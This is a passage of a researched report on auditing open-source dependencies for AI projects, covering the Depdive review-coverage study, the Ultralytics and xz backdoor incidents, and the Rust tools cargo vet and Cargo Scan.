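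The problem is much bigger for a project that trains or runs its own models. LiteLLM's gateway doesn't need PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, because it mainly forwards requests to models running elsewhere. PyTorch's wheels contain a large amount of compiled C++, and the versions for Nvidia's graphics chips also contain or install compiled code for those chips. A team could read all of PyTorch's Python files and still know very little about most of the code it was about to run.

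PyTorch's C++ source is public, so the team could also read it, at the same 150 lines an hour, and then build PyTorch from that source instead of installing the wheel. The team can't do this for some of Nvidia's libraries, such as cuDNN, because Nvidia doesn't publish their full source. Unless the team reverse-engineers these libraries, it has to trust Nvidia.

Another approach is fuzzing, which means running a program many times with automatically generated inputs and watching for unusual behaviour. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes Lily, a fuzzing tool that looks for back doors. Its developers tried it on 63 commits and releases containing back doors, some real and some made for the test. Lily detected the back door in 90% of runs on commits and 83% of runs on releases, and it detected every back door at least once in 20 runs.

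These detection rates are higher than those of most of the human reviewers, but they come from different material. The test covered 13 programs, including libsndfile, an audio library that one of LiteLLM's dependencies uses. Each program needs a harness, a small piece of code that feeds it inputs. Lily did worse on some older releases, including those of libsndfile, because their harnesses were less developed. PyTorch is far larger than libsndfile, so a fuzzer would probably reach a smaller share of its code.

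### Ways to read less

The simplest way to reduce the work is to use fewer packages. Under the assumptions above, each package takes 200 hours to review in the first year and 40 hours a year after that. Dropping one also removes any transitive dependencies that no other package needs. People who use LiteLLM only as a library can leave out the 25 optional packages for the gateway, which would save about 5,000 hours in the first year. BerriAI has also begun to offer litellm-core, a version without the gateway's dashboard and optional extras, although in late November users still had to build it themselves. It needs the same packages at runtime as the ordinary library, so reviewers would have less of LiteLLM's own code to read but the same dependencies.

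Removing a package is worthwhile only if the team can do without it or replace it with less code, so rewriting aiohttp to avoid reading it would make little sense.

Reviewing only the changes saves more work. Upkeep for the 72 packages takes a fifth as much work as reading them all again. A team that can't spare nine staff-years for the first review could skip it and read only what changes from then on. This would miss any malware already present, but it would cover the situation in both LiteLLM attacks, where the malware arrived in a new release of an established package.

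This approach works only if the reviewed version is the one that gets installed. LiteLLM says that its official Docker image pins its dependencies, but 12 of the 72 packages in the requirements file have only a minimum version or a range. The installer may pick a newer release of any of these, or of transitive dependencies missing from the file, before anyone has read it. FutureSearch, the company whose employee discovered the March malware, calculated that 88% of packages that depend on LiteLLM had version requirements that would have accepted a malicious release during the attack. A lock file solves the problem for the team's own installations, but if the team publishes a library, its users' installers don't use the lock file and choose versions again.

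The team can also choose which packages to read first, and it makes sense to start with those that handle credentials, open network connections or launch other programs. On LiteLLM's list, azure-identity and boto3 deal with access to cloud services, while tzdata only supplies time zone data. Reading the 15 most sensitive packages in full would take 3,000 hours, or just under two staff-years.

Python does not restrict packages to their stated purpose, so a malicious release of tzdata could read the same passwords as a malicious release of boto3. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that participants in an industry meeting suggested restricting what code can do, by making it declare its capabilities in advance or running it in a sandbox. They also noted that sandboxing works poorly for languages that can create and run new code while a program is running, and Python is one of these. Without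 such restrictions, reviewers can use a ranking to decide where to begin, but they should still check the low-ranked packages for startup hooks and unexpected network access, which takes far less time than reading them in full.

Even with all these savings, the work is too much for most small teams. Much of it is also duplicated, because thousands of other projects use aiohttp and their teams would have to read the same lines. Organisations could reduce this duplication by sharing audits, and tools that pick out the lines most worth reading could reduce the work for each team. Language models can also read the code more cheaply than people can.

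## How much of popular packages' code has been reviewed: the Depdive study

A team that installs a popular package may assume that the package's developers have checked each other's changes. If they have, the team could skip reading much of the code. In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) tested this assumption on the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries: PyPI, npm, Crates.io and RubyGems (for the language Ruby). They examined the latest ten updates to each package as of the end of 2021.

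Depdive, a tool written for the study, calculates an update's code review coverage, which is the share of its changed lines that someone other than their author reviewed.

### How Depdive traces a line to a reviewer

A source repository stores a project's history as a series of commits, each a set of changes with a named author. On GitHub, developers can propose commits in a pull request, which other people can discuss before somebody merges it into the project. Maintainers can often skip pull requests and add commits directly.

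Depdive compares an old and a new version of a package in four steps:

1. It downloads both versions from the registry and finds the commit that each was built from, called the release commit. To do this it relies on the project's version tags.
2. It compares the downloaded files with the repository at the release commits. It lists phantom files and also phantom lines, which are changes between the two published versions that did not happen in the repository.
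3. It traces each remaining added or removed line to the commit responsible, using a standard command called "git blame".
4. It checks GitHub for evidence that a second person handled that commit.

Depdive counts code as reviewed if it finds any of four kinds of evidence: a review of the pull request in GitHub's own review tool, a pull request opened by one account and merged by another, a commit whose author and committer (the person who added it to the repository) are different accounts, or a record from Gerrit or Prow, two outside review tools. A person merging a bot's pull request counts, but one bot merging another bot's work does not.

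The coverage is then

reviewed changed lines ÷ all changed lines traced to a commit.

Suppose a new version of a package has 220 changed lines. Twenty of them are in a new file that isn't in the repository, so Depdive lists it as a phantom file and leaves it out of the calculation. Of the other 200 lines, 120 came from an outsider's pull request that a maintainer reviewed, and 30 came from a pull request that one maintainer opened and another merged without comment. Depdive counts both as reviewed. A maintainer added the last 50 lines directly. The coverage is (120 + 30) ÷ 200, or 75%.

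The coverage would still be 75% if build_info.py contained malware, and the startup hook in LiteLLM 1.82.8 would not have lowered it either. A user therefore has to check Depdive's list of phantom files and lines as well as the percentage.

### Results

Depdive managed to analyse 24,944 updates to 3,214 packages.

| Registry | Updates with a phantom file | Median coverage | Updates fully reviewed | Updates not reviewed at all | Packages with every update fully reviewed |
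|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 34.3% | 52.7% | 24.3% | 30.0% | 20.8% |
| Crates.io | 1.9% | 42.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% | 11.9% |
| RubyGems | 6.0% | 31.0% | 5.1% | 31.3% | 3.4% |
| npm | 34.7% | 5.9% | 1.2% | 48.9% | 0.5% |
| All four | 20.1% | 27.2% | 11.0% | 36.5% | 9.0% |

The remaining 52.5% of updates were partly reviewed. PyPI had the best review coverage, but even there only about one package in five had all its updates in the study fully reviewed, and slightly more (23.7%) had no reviewed code in any update.

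Most updates had either very high or very low coverage. Imtiaz and Williams attribute the low figures to small projects, where maintainers review outsiders' changes but add their own without review. Packages from large organisations such as Google and Amazon's cloud division were more likely to have full coverage in every update. Some careful projects narrowly missed this, including NumPy, the numerical library that much AI software depends on. The unreviewed commits in such projects often changed only documentation or settings, or copied a change already reviewed on another branch.

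### Why harmless packages have phantom files

More than a third of PyPI updates had a phantom file, but hardly any of these files are likely to be malicious. Depdive found 146,564 phantom files in the PyPI updates, of which 46.1% were automatically generated C and C++ header files and 7.4% were compiled code. Both are common in packages with a C++ core, such as the machine-learning library TensorFlow.

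About 16% of the phantom files were Python files, and many of these were probably also generated during the build. Other phantom files were on the developer's machine and got into the package by accident. Phantom lines had similar causes. In about half of the PyPI updates that had phantom lines, some were in `_version.py`, where build tools write the version number and date.

A user can't investigate thousands of generated headers, but a phantom file that is new in a release is worth checking. A new one doesn't prove an attack, since about half of the packages with phantom files had them in only some of their updates.

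### Do the maintainers agree?

Imtiaz and Williams emailed the maintainers of 945 packages a report on one update to their package, and 96 replied. Of those, 47 agreed fully with the analysis, 33 agreed partly and 16 disagreed. 12.5% said they always required code review, while 28.2% said they rarely or never did. The response rate was low, at about one in ten, and maintainers who care about review may have been more likely to answer.

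The most common objection, from 15 maintainers, was that the unreviewed changes affected only documentation or configuration. Imtiaz and Williams counted these changes anyway, because attackers have planted malware by adding a malicious package to a project's list of dependencies, which is stored in a configuration file. Eight maintainers said the measure made no sense for them because they worked alone. That explains their low coverage, but users of their packages still depend on one person's judgment of the code.

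### Limits of the study

Depdive failed on 26.4% of the selected updates, mostly because the repository had no tag for the version. Projects that don't tag their releases may also be less careful about review, in which case the true coverage is lower than the table shows. Depdive also missed some reviews, which makes its coverage figures too low. Seven maintainers said they had reviewed the code that Depdive counted as unreviewed, but in a place it did not check.

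Depdive's handling of compiled code is a bigger problem for AI libraries. Depdive counts only changes to files that are in the published package. A wheel with a compiled C++ engine usually doesn't contain the C++ source, so the reported review coverage can be 100% even if nobody reviewed any changes to the engine. Imtiaz and Williams suggest running Depdive on the source archive instead and compiling the package from that archive.

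The tool also relies on the package's metadata to name the right repository. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on reproducible packages, describes a method that uses phantom files and other signs to check the link between a package and its repository. It warns that the method can catch an accidental wrong link but cannot prove that a package was built from the linked source.

The study covers only recent changes. Even if all the code in a package's last ten updates was reviewed, most of the package may be older code that nobody reviewed.

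### Newer measurements

There seems to be no newer study that repeats the line-by-line measurement, but several from 2026 cover parts of it.

In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) examined differences between packages and their source repositories. They collected 12,180 releases of popular PyPI packages, excluded those with compiled parts, and tried to rebuild the other 10,449 from source with two automated tools, Macaron and OSS Rebuild. Macaron succeeded for 68.0% and OSS Rebuild for 56.5%. They then compared the Python files in the published wheels with the source each tool used, ignoring comments and formatting. The files matched for 83.9% of Macaron's rebuilds and 93.8% of OSS Rebuild's.

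These high rates leave out the failed rebuilds. The matches make up only 57% and 53% of all 10,449 releases. Both tools failed on a release of azure-identity, one of the sensitive packages on LiteLLM's list. A release can lack a match because of a generated file or a missing download, not only because someone tampered with it.

Comparing whole wheels is harder still. Only 15.4% of Macaron's rebuilds and 19.1% of OSS Rebuild's were byte-for-byte identical to the published wheel, so a user who rejected every wheel that differed from its rebuild would reject most of PyPI. Many of the differences were trivial, such as the recorded version of the build tool.

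AI agents now write many pull requests. Bodkin and colleagues found that in open-source AI projects, someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no detected AI use. The rate was below 30% for merged pull requests from accounts that used automation to submit hundreds a quarter.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that about 14% of pull requests written by people had been merged without any human review. For those written by AI agents, the figure was over 50% in mid-2025 but had fallen close to 14% by early 2026. However, in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had told the agent to write it. Whether this counts as independent review is debatable. Agarwal and colleagues show that if it does, agents' code gets more independent review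 than people's code, and if it doesn't, agents' code gets less. Under Depdive's rules, such code would count as reviewed if the agent had its own bot account and the developer merged the pull request.

These rates can't be compared directly with PyPI's median coverage of 52.7%, though they look much better. They give a three-line pull request the same weight as one of 3,000 lines, and they exclude commits that maintainers add directly.

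### Ultralytics: a clean repository and an infected package

The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics shows how little code review on GitHub helps if the attacker changes the package afterwards. For the first two of the four malicious versions, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, the attacker tampered with a cache of files that GitHub's automation reused when it built the package, according to PyPI. The malicious code got in during the build, and the project's usual workflow then published the result with valid attestations. The attacker uploaded the other two, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, directly to PyPI with an old token that the project had never revoked.

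Even if two people had reviewed every commit in the repository, all four versions would still have contained the malware. Depdive would probably have listed the safe_run function in the first two as phantom lines, because the attacker had added it to an existing file, but the coverage would not have changed. The last two had no matching activity in the repository, so Depdive would presumably have found no tag and given no result. A missing result should have worried a user, but it would have been easy to ignore because 17% of the updates in the study had the same problem.

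Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, reports that the discovery came after a user warned that version 8.3.41 on PyPI did not match the code on GitHub. Another user complained that the package was using 100% of the processor. According to Schulz and colleagues, the malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours.

### xz: an attacker with the right to approve code

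The attacker who put a back door in xz-utils in 2024 was one of its maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan and had sent the project useful patches since late 2021. Several other users, probably also fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the founder, Lasse Collin, to hand over control. Collin replied that xz was "an unpaid hobby project" and that long-term mental health problems had limited his work on it (*Timeline of the xz open source attack*, 2024). Jia Tan became co-maintainer and could then add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024).

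The back door had two parts. In February 2024 Jia Tan committed compressed test files to the repository with the malicious program hidden inside. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the script that extracted and activated it was only in the release archives. Malka explains that anyone who built xz from the repository got a harmless program. The version built from the archive would have let the attacker run commands on some Linux servers without logging in. Freund discovered the back door after noticing that logins took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

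Comparing the archive with the repository would have shown the script, build-to-host.m4, as a phantom file. But release archives of xz normally contain several scripts that are not in the repository, and build-to-host.m4 has the same name as a standard one. A reviewer would have had to compare the script with the standard copy to find the malicious lines.

Collin did sometimes check Jia Tan's archives. In the notes on Tukaani, the project's website, Collin describes noticing wrong file permissions in the archive for an earlier version, 5.4.5, and comparing it with one built locally. Nothing else was wrong, so Collin let the release go ahead.

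### What an approval proves

Requiring two people to handle every change gives some protection, because an attacker who has stolen one maintainer's account must also fool a second person to get code into the project. The October attacker at LiteLLM failed to get a malicious change approved and had to switch the rule off.

But a recorded approval doesn't prove that anyone else read the code. Of the commits that Depdive counted as reviewed, 60.1% had a review in GitHub's review tool. The other 39.9% counted because an account other than the author's had merged or committed them. Even a formal review may be superficial or miss important problems, as the experiments with planted flaws showed.

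In xz, one of Jia Tan's commits added a stray dot to a build file. The dot made a test for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can access, always fail, so xz was built without that protection. The commit lists Collin as the committer, so Depdive would have counted it as reviewed. The *Timeline* considers it more likely that Collin missed the dot than that Jia Tan forged the name, and Collin later found no sign of forged committers.

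Reviewers may also check code less carefully when they trust its author. *Trusting code in the wild* (2024) surveyed 241 Rust developers on how they would review changes by various contributors to packages they use. In about 30% of cases they saw no need to review the person's code, and in another 30% they would only skim it, though some seem to have been thinking of contributions to their own projects instead. Jia Tan had earned this kind of trust. After the attack, Collin reviewed Jia Tan's commits since December 2022 and judged the great majority to be fine. According to Tukaani, removing the malicious files would have meant dropping only eight commits. Even Collin, who knew the code better than anyone, didn't publish the finished review notes until the end of May 2024, two months after the discovery.

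An approval is worthless if the reviewer is an accomplice, or if the attacker opens a pull request from one account and approves it from another. Imtiaz and Williams acknowledge that this would defeat Depdive. They suggest that a better tool would also consider who the reviewers are, but Jia Tan would have passed as an experienced maintainer. Stolen accounts can also make an approval worthless, as in the October attack on LiteLLM.

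AI reviewers make approvals even harder to interpret. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files for coding agents. AI tools had reviewed 35.3% of them. In 5.5% of those where both author and reviewer could be identified, AI had written the change and was the only reviewer. The paper uses the term "review hollowing" for a review that never addresses the change in question. This can easily happen with instruction files, because 69% of the changes to them were part of larger pull requests.

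A team could still reduce its own reading by skipping lines already reviewed upstream. If those lines made up 52.7% (the PyPI median) of the changed lines in LiteLLM's 72 packages, the estimated upkeep would fall from 2,880 hours a year to about 1,360. This estimate is rough because the median describes a typical update, not the share of all lines reviewed, and the team would also have to check phantom files.

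A team would be safer using the coverage to decide what order to read the code in: new phantom files first, then unreviewed lines, then the rest if there is time. A team that always stopped after the unreviewed lines would have missed the dot in xz.

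## Sharing and shortening human audits: cargo vet and Cargo Scan

Upstream review is patchy, so people who want reviewed code often have to read it themselves. In *Trusting code in the wild*, only 24% of the Rust developers surveyed often reviewed a dependency before adding or updating it, and some said reviewing every change was infeasible.

Two tools for the programming language Rust try to make human code audits manageable. Mozilla's cargo vet lets projects reuse each other's audits. Cargo Scan, a research tool, picks out the code that could do harm so that an auditor can skip the rest.

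Rust developers call their packages crates, publish them on the registry crates.io and install them with a program named Cargo. Crates can be malicious, and *Cargo Sherlock* (Hassnain, Basu and colleagues, 2025) gives rustdecimal and faster_log as examples.

### What an audit record vouches for

Cargo vet checks a project's dependency tree against a list of audit records, which the project keeps in its own source repository. In each record, an auditor states that they inspected a particular version of a crate and found that it met certain criteria. The check normally runs whenever a developer proposes a change, and it fails if the change adds a crate or version without a suitable record.

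*Cargo Vet*, Mozilla's manual for the tool, defines two standard criteria. One, "safe-to-run", is essentially a check for malware. A crate meets it if a developer can compile, run and test the crate without harmful surprises, such as it reading sensitive files, installing software, contacting untrusted servers or mining cryptocurrency.

The stricter criterion, "safe-to-deploy", also requires that the crate not introduce a serious vulnerability, even by accident, into production software that handles untrusted input. The auditor does not have to check all of the crate's logic, but must understand every use of powerful functions, such as those for file access, and every block of code marked "unsafe", in which the programmer may do things that Rust's protection against memory errors normally forbids.

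By default, cargo vet requires safe-to-deploy for code that goes into the finished product or helps build it, and safe-to-run for code that developers use only for testing. Projects can add their own criteria. Google's Fuchsia operating system project, for example, grades the risk from unsafe code on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (high).

The cargo vet manual warns that the code on GitHub may differ from the code on crates.io, so cargo vet directs the auditor to the published version. In both LiteLLM attacks, the code reviewed by an auditor working this way would have included the malicious code.

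### Reading only what has changed

An auditor can also record that they have read the changes between two versions. If one person has audited version 1.2 in full and another has audited the changes from 1.2 to 1.2.1, cargo vet accepts version 1.2.1. The second person certifies that the crate still meets the criteria after the changes, and may need to read some of the older code to be sure.

When a version has no record, cargo vet looks for the shortest way to cover it. The manual gives an example in which an update leaves three crates unaudited:

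- foo 1.2.1 differs by 10 lines from version 1.2, which already has an audit.
- bar 1.5 differs by 253 lines from an audited version with a higher number, 2.1.1. Comparisons can run backwards as well as forwards.
- baz 1.3 has no audited relative, so someone has to read all 2,033 lines.

The total backlog is 2,296 lines, or about 15 hours of work at 150 lines an hour. Almost 90% of it comes from baz.

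A project can shrink this backlog by importing audits from an organisation it trusts. In another example in the manual, with the same version of baz, cargo vet reports that importing Mozilla's audits would reduce the work to a 17-line comparison. The table applies this reduction to the first example.

| Crate | Lines to read without the import | Lines to read with the import |
|---|---|---|
| foo 1.2.1 | 10 | 10 |
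| bar 1.5 | 253 | 253 |
| baz 1.3 | 2,033 | 17 |
| Total | 2,296 | 280 |

The remaining 280 lines would take less than two hours. These crates are invented. Importing another organisation's audits saves no work if that organisation has never audited the crate.

### How much work projects can share

To import audits, a project adds the web address of another organisation's audit file to its settings. Mozilla maintains an index of such files, and cargo vet searches it for audits the project still needs. A project that imports another organisation's audits, such as Google's, does not also get the audits that organisation imports. Mozilla chose this so that each project decides directly whom it trusts.

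The case for sharing audits depends on how many crates different projects have in common. In the manual, Mozilla compares three large projects. Firefox listed 406 crates from crates.io, wasmtime (a program that runs WebAssembly code) listed 310, and the Rust compiler listed 357. The three had 107 crates in common, and each shared about half of its crates with at least one of the others.

By a rough estimate from these figures, sharing audits would leave the three teams with 30% fewer crates to audit. Working separately, they would have to audit 406 + 310 + 357 = 1,073 crates. If about half of those entries are shared, and 107 crates account for three entries each, then roughly another 108 crates are common to exactly two projects. Together the teams would have about 750 different crates to audit. The real saving would be somewhat smaller because the projects may use different versions of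 a crate, and someone would then have to read the differences. More participants would increase the saving.

Developers use the system this way. In a discussion of new crates for testing Firefox, a Mozilla developer listed four for which the project could use the versions Google had audited, to "avoid having to vet them". The drawback is that a project may choose an older version because it has an audit, and so miss later fixes.

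Cargo vet is still a niche tool. Its Lib.rs page showed about 13,900 downloads a month in January 2026, many of which may have come from automated build systems.

### Quick audits at Google

Several of Google's open-source projects used to audit the same crates separately. They began sharing audits among themselves and then published them, as Google's *Open sourcing our Rust crate audits* (2023) describes. Under Google's standards, a check for malicious code may be enough for a tool that only its developers run, while code shipped to users usually needs a stricter audit.

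The *cargo-vet* instructions for ChromeOS, Google's operating system for laptops, require only a light audit. Developers check whether a crate contains obviously malicious code and whether it implements cryptography. If it does implement cryptography, they pass it to a specialist. Someone mildly familiar with Rust should be able to skim a 1,000-line crate for both in under five minutes.

That is 12,000 lines an hour, 80 times the 150 lines an hour that careful inspection allows. At this speed the 2,296-line backlog would take less than 12 minutes. Review is this fast because ChromeOS asks only for "locally obvious" problems and does not expect an in-depth review of the logic. A reader at this pace might well notice a text-formatting crate that opens a network connection, but would be much less likely to notice carefully disguised malware.

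The instructions also let auditors ignore a crate's test code, because ChromeOS never runs it. That is reasonable, but auditors should not ignore other test files, because the xz attacker hid malware in such files.

ChromeOS has a soft guideline that developers should contact its Rust steering committee if a change would add 10,000 or more lines to the audit backlog. The committee can help organise the audit or grant temporary exemptions so that work isn't held up. The guideline is understandable, since 10,000 lines would take 67 hours to audit at the careful rate, but it also means that the largest additions, where an attacker has the most room to hide malicious code, are among the most likely to be accepted unread.

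ChromeOS does not automatically accept audits from outside Google, because Google's security rules require its own staff to review imported crates. Other organisations can use ChromeOS's audits, but many of the older ones came from a previous system and list only "ChromeOS" or "Android Legacy" as the auditor, so an outsider cannot tell who read the code.

### Trusting the auditor

When Mozilla introduced cargo vet for Firefox, *Securing our Rust supply chain with cargo-vet* (Holley, 2022) acknowledged that nobody can independently verify that an auditor did the work properly. Mozilla therefore appointed a group to approve new audits. The cargo vet manual recommends that a project accept audits only from people it would trust to approve a stranger's code on their own.

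At the Bytecode Alliance, which develops wasmtime, maintainers add the audit records when an outsider's contribution needs a new crate. If the contributor later rewrites the contribution, the maintainers check that the records and version numbers are still the same. Otherwise a contributor could get a harmless version approved and then swap in a different one.

Sharing audits also spreads mistakes. If Google's auditor misses a payload, every project that imports Google's audits accepts it. Requiring audits from several organisations would help, and Mozilla has considered adding that option to cargo vet, but it would reduce the amount of work that sharing saves.

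Hassnain and colleagues propose making such trust explicit. Their tool, Cargo Sherlock, uses a list of assumptions that might justify using a crate, each weighted by how doubtful it is. It then finds the set of assumptions with the lowest total weight that together imply the crate is safe.

In the paper's example, a developer wants to use aho_corasick, a crate by Alice that depends on memchr, a crate by Bob. The assumption that Alice is trustworthy has a cost of 20, and the same assumption about Bob has a cost of 5. Two more assumptions have a cost of 10 each: that memchr is safe if Bob is trustworthy, and that aho_corasick is safe if Alice is trustworthy and memchr is safe. This argument's total cost is 20 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 45. An argument from the crate's popularity would have a cost of 50, so Cargo Sherlock reports the one about Alice and Bob. If the developer comes to trust Alice less,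 they can raise the cost of trusting her, and the tool will look for a better argument.

In the researchers' tests, fake crates with names resembling those of popular crates generally had much higher costs. But the costs are judgments that a user can change, so a low total means only that the crate is easy to justify under those judgments.

Cargo vet has two shortcuts that rely on trust in a publisher instead of an audit of each release. A project can declare a developer a trusted publisher of a crate (unrelated to PyPI's Trusted Publishing) and accept all of that developer's releases of it until a chosen date. The manual calls this a heuristic, because the developer may not have written or reviewed all the code. An organisation can also issue a wildcard audit for a crate it publishes itself, vouching for every release from a given account for up to a year ahead.

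These shortcuts would not have stopped an attack like the October one on LiteLLM, because a trust entry for the company's pipeline would have let the malicious version through. Under the ordinary rules, cargo vet would have rejected that version until someone audited it.

The expiry dates limit how long a mistaken judgment stays in effect, but they need upkeep. In August 2025, expired entries caused the Bytecode Alliance's automatic checks to fail and affected projects that imported its audits.

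### Exemptions and real coverage in Firefox

Setting up cargo vet takes about five minutes and puts all of a project's existing dependencies on a list of exemptions, so the project passes the check from the first day even if nobody has read any of their code. After that, cargo vet requires audits of new crates and new versions, while the team audits the exempted ones as time permits.

Firefox had almost 400 third-party crates in June 2022, and most of them were exempt, according to Holley. Mozilla has made real progress since then, but in April 2026, almost four years after the launch, its configuration for Firefox still contained 104 exemptions (100 for safe-to-deploy and four for safe-to-run). If Firefox still used the 406 crates given in the manual, about a quarter of them would be exempt. It may well use more by now, which would make the share smaller.

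A crate with an exemption may still have been partly audited. Firefox has an exemption for version 0.4.3 of alsa, a crate for sound on Linux, but Mozilla's audit file contains audits of the changes from 0.4.3 to 0.7.0, then to 0.8.1 and then to 0.9.1. Only the code of version 0.4.3 itself has no audit.

The exemptions do not include every unaudited crate. Firefox's settings also waive the audit requirement for two crates, tokio-reactor and tokio-threadpool, on the grounds that the project lists them only to hold them at a certain version.

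The audits vary in what they prove. In September 2025 Firefox's audit file began with 78 wildcard audits, mostly for crates that Mozilla's staff wrote or maintain. Of the 17 individual audits that came next in the alphabetical list, 11 covered the changes between versions and six covered a whole version. Firefox also imports audits from five sources: Google, the Bytecode Alliance, Embark Studios, ISRG (the non-profit that runs the certificate service Let's Encrypt) and a separate Mozilla collection. A crate can therefore pass the check because someone outside Mozilla read it in full, several people each read one set of changes, or Mozilla trusts an employee's release process.

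Some exemptions are likely to stay. In *Reduce cargo-vet exemptions in the Rust workspace*, lucarlig describes an IBM project that made cargo vet a required check and left a set of "temporary" exemptions. Nobody was assigned to reduce them. Teams have little incentive to shorten such a list, because the check passes either way.

### How Cargo Scan finds the code worth reading

Sharing reduces the number of audits but does not make any one of them quicker. Zoghbi, Thien and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Rust Crates Effectively*, built Cargo Scan for that purpose. It searches a crate for potentially dangerous operations, which the researchers call effects. There are three main kinds:

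- system calls, such as reading a file, opening a network connection, starting another program or reading environment variables
- unsafe operations, such as following a raw memory address or calling code in another language, usually C
- the creation of a function that contains an effect and that other code may run later

Malware that steals credentials needs several of these effects, because it has to read the credentials and then send them somewhere. Code without any effects can still return wrong results, but it cannot read a password file or contact a server on its own.

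Whether an effect is dangerous often depends on how the rest of the program uses it. For example, a crate might have a public function, read_file, that opens any file the calling code names. A program might use it to load its own settings or to read someone's private keys. The auditor can mark the effect as safe, unsafe, or "caller-checked", which means its safety depends on the caller.

For a caller-checked effect, Cargo Scan shows the auditor every function that calls the one containing the effect, and the auditor makes the same decision about each caller. If a caller first checks that the file is in a permitted folder, the auditor can mark that use as safe and stop. Otherwise, the search continues up to the crate's public functions, and from there into other crates that use them. When Cargo Scan cannot determine which of several versions of a function will run, it gathers the effects of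 all the versions it can find in the package and leaves the decision to the auditor.

Cargo Scan can also prepare default audits of a project's dependencies. It marks every effect in them as caller-checked, then shows only those that the main crate can reach. This saves a lot of reading if a project uses only a few functions from a large library. The Cargo Scan documentation also describes a non-interactive mode that lists every effect with its file, line and column.

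The researchers ran the tool on the 10,000 most downloaded crates. It found no effects in 3,434 of them, and about 85% of all effects were in roughly 3% of the crates. An auditor with limited time could therefore skim about a third of these crates and concentrate on a few hundred.

### What the audit of hyper found

To test Cargo Scan on a realistic task, Zoghbi and colleagues audited hyper, a widely used library for web connections, and its dependencies. There were 30 packages with all optional features switched on. Cargo Scan presented only 17 of them for auditing, because hyper could not reach any unresolved effects in the other 13.

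They also audited all the effects in the seven crates of hyper's standard build. On average, 30.8% of a crate's effects depended on the caller, and the auditors had to look at 3.1 places per caller-checked effect, including the place where it occurred, so following calls added only modestly to the work. The functions they had to inspect totaled 4,292 lines. Starting from default audits reduced this to 3,145 lines, more than 90% of them in hyper itself and in bytes, a crate for handling blocks of data. Reading those 3,145 lines carefully would still take about 21 hours.

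The paper's abstract gives a much more striking figure, a median of 0.2% of lines, but the main text gives the median as 0.4%. For each package, the researchers calculated the percentage of lines that belonged to functions needing inspection, counting the whole function even if only one line had an effect. They then took the median across packages, so neither number is the share of all the code that the auditors read.

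The median was probably calculated over all 30 packages, with the 13 that had nothing to inspect counted as 0%. It would then fall among the lowest nonzero percentages, and would stay tiny even if the auditors had to read every line of the largest crates. The mean, 13.1%, is a better guide to the work involved, although it gives small packages as much weight as large ones.

Zoghbi, Thien and colleagues (2025) had reported a median of 13.2% in the abstract of a conference talk with the same title. This is so close to the later mean that they may have mislabelled a mean as a median, but they may also have changed the method. The abstract also described over 85% of the 1,000 most popular crates as safe without manual inspection, compared with about 34% of the top 10,000 in the 2026 paper. The samples differ, but such a large gap suggests that the definition of an effect also changed. The 2026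 figures are better to use because the paper explains how the researchers obtained them.

The researchers measured how much code they had to inspect. They did not plant malicious code to see whether auditors would find it, so these percentages do not measure how likely an auditor is to catch malware.

### Code outside the analysis

Cargo Scan does not analyse build scripts, which a crate can run on the developer's machine during compilation. These scripts are Rust's counterpart to setup.py and an obvious place for a payload, so an auditor has to read them separately. The Rust Foundation's *Technology Report 2025* (2025) mentions research into making them safer. Cargo vet's rules cover build scripts, but compiling a new crate before anyone audits it still runs its script.

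Cargo Scan also cannot yet limit an audit to the changes between two versions. This makes it harder to combine with cargo vet, which gets much of its saving from such comparisons. When a crate calls a C library, Cargo Scan can flag the call, but someone still has to examine the C code.

Cargo vet normally checks only crates from crates.io and treats code from other places, such as a GitHub repository, as trusted. If a project uses a modified copy of a public crate, the team has to specify whether cargo vet should require an audit for it.

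Even when a tool points to the right line, the auditor may misjudge it. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) describes an AI agent that searched 19 crates and the Linux kernel's Rust code for flaws in unsafe code. It found 213 confirmed cases of undefined behaviour, where Rust no longer guarantees what the program will do. Of these, 191 could occur even if the program using the crate contained no unsafe code. These flaws were accidental, but an attacker could plant a similar one, and an auditor might well mark it as safe.

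### Why Python is harder to audit

Neither tool works on Python packages, which make up most of a typical AI project. Cargo vet depends on Cargo's dependency information, and Cargo Scan depends on Rust's type and module system. It is unclear whether Python developers regularly use any comparable system for sharing audits. Pip-audit, despite its name, and PyPI's attestations do not fill this role, because neither records whether anyone has read the code.

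The audit records would be fairly easy to adapt to other languages, since a list of names, versions and criteria could describe any package. But a Python record would have to identify the exact wheel, whereas crates.io distributes each version of a crate as a single source archive, which the user's machine compiles. The Depdive study found that phantom files are much rarer in Rust crates than in PyPI packages, which also makes it easier to compare a crate with its repository.

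Narrowing down the code to read would be much harder in C, C++ or JavaScript than in Rust. Mozilla gives the example of a complicated text-processing crate in Rust that has no unsafe code and imports no powerful functions. Such a crate has few ways to harm the rest of the program, so an auditor can rule out most dangers without studying every line. Mozilla contrasts this with C and C++, which do not protect against memory errors by default, and with JavaScript, where different parts of a program share an environment that any of them can alter.

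Python protects against most memory errors, but in other respects it is more like JavaScript. A Python package can replace functions in other packages while the program is running, build a function's name from pieces of text, or decode a string and run it as code. Harmless libraries do some of these things too, so a tool that followed function calls in the source would either miss some dangerous calls or flag a lot of ordinary code.

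Google's Capslock does a similar analysis for Go, so the method is not limited to Rust. If a tool could reduce the reading for LiteLLM's 72 packages to 13%, the first review would take a little over one staff-year instead of nine.

In the meantime, AI libraries partly written in Rust, such as LiteLLM, can use cargo vet for their Rust crates. LiteLLM's developers would benefit directly, but a user who installs the finished wheel would also need evidence that its machine code came from the audited source.

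## Scanning a whole registry: PyPI

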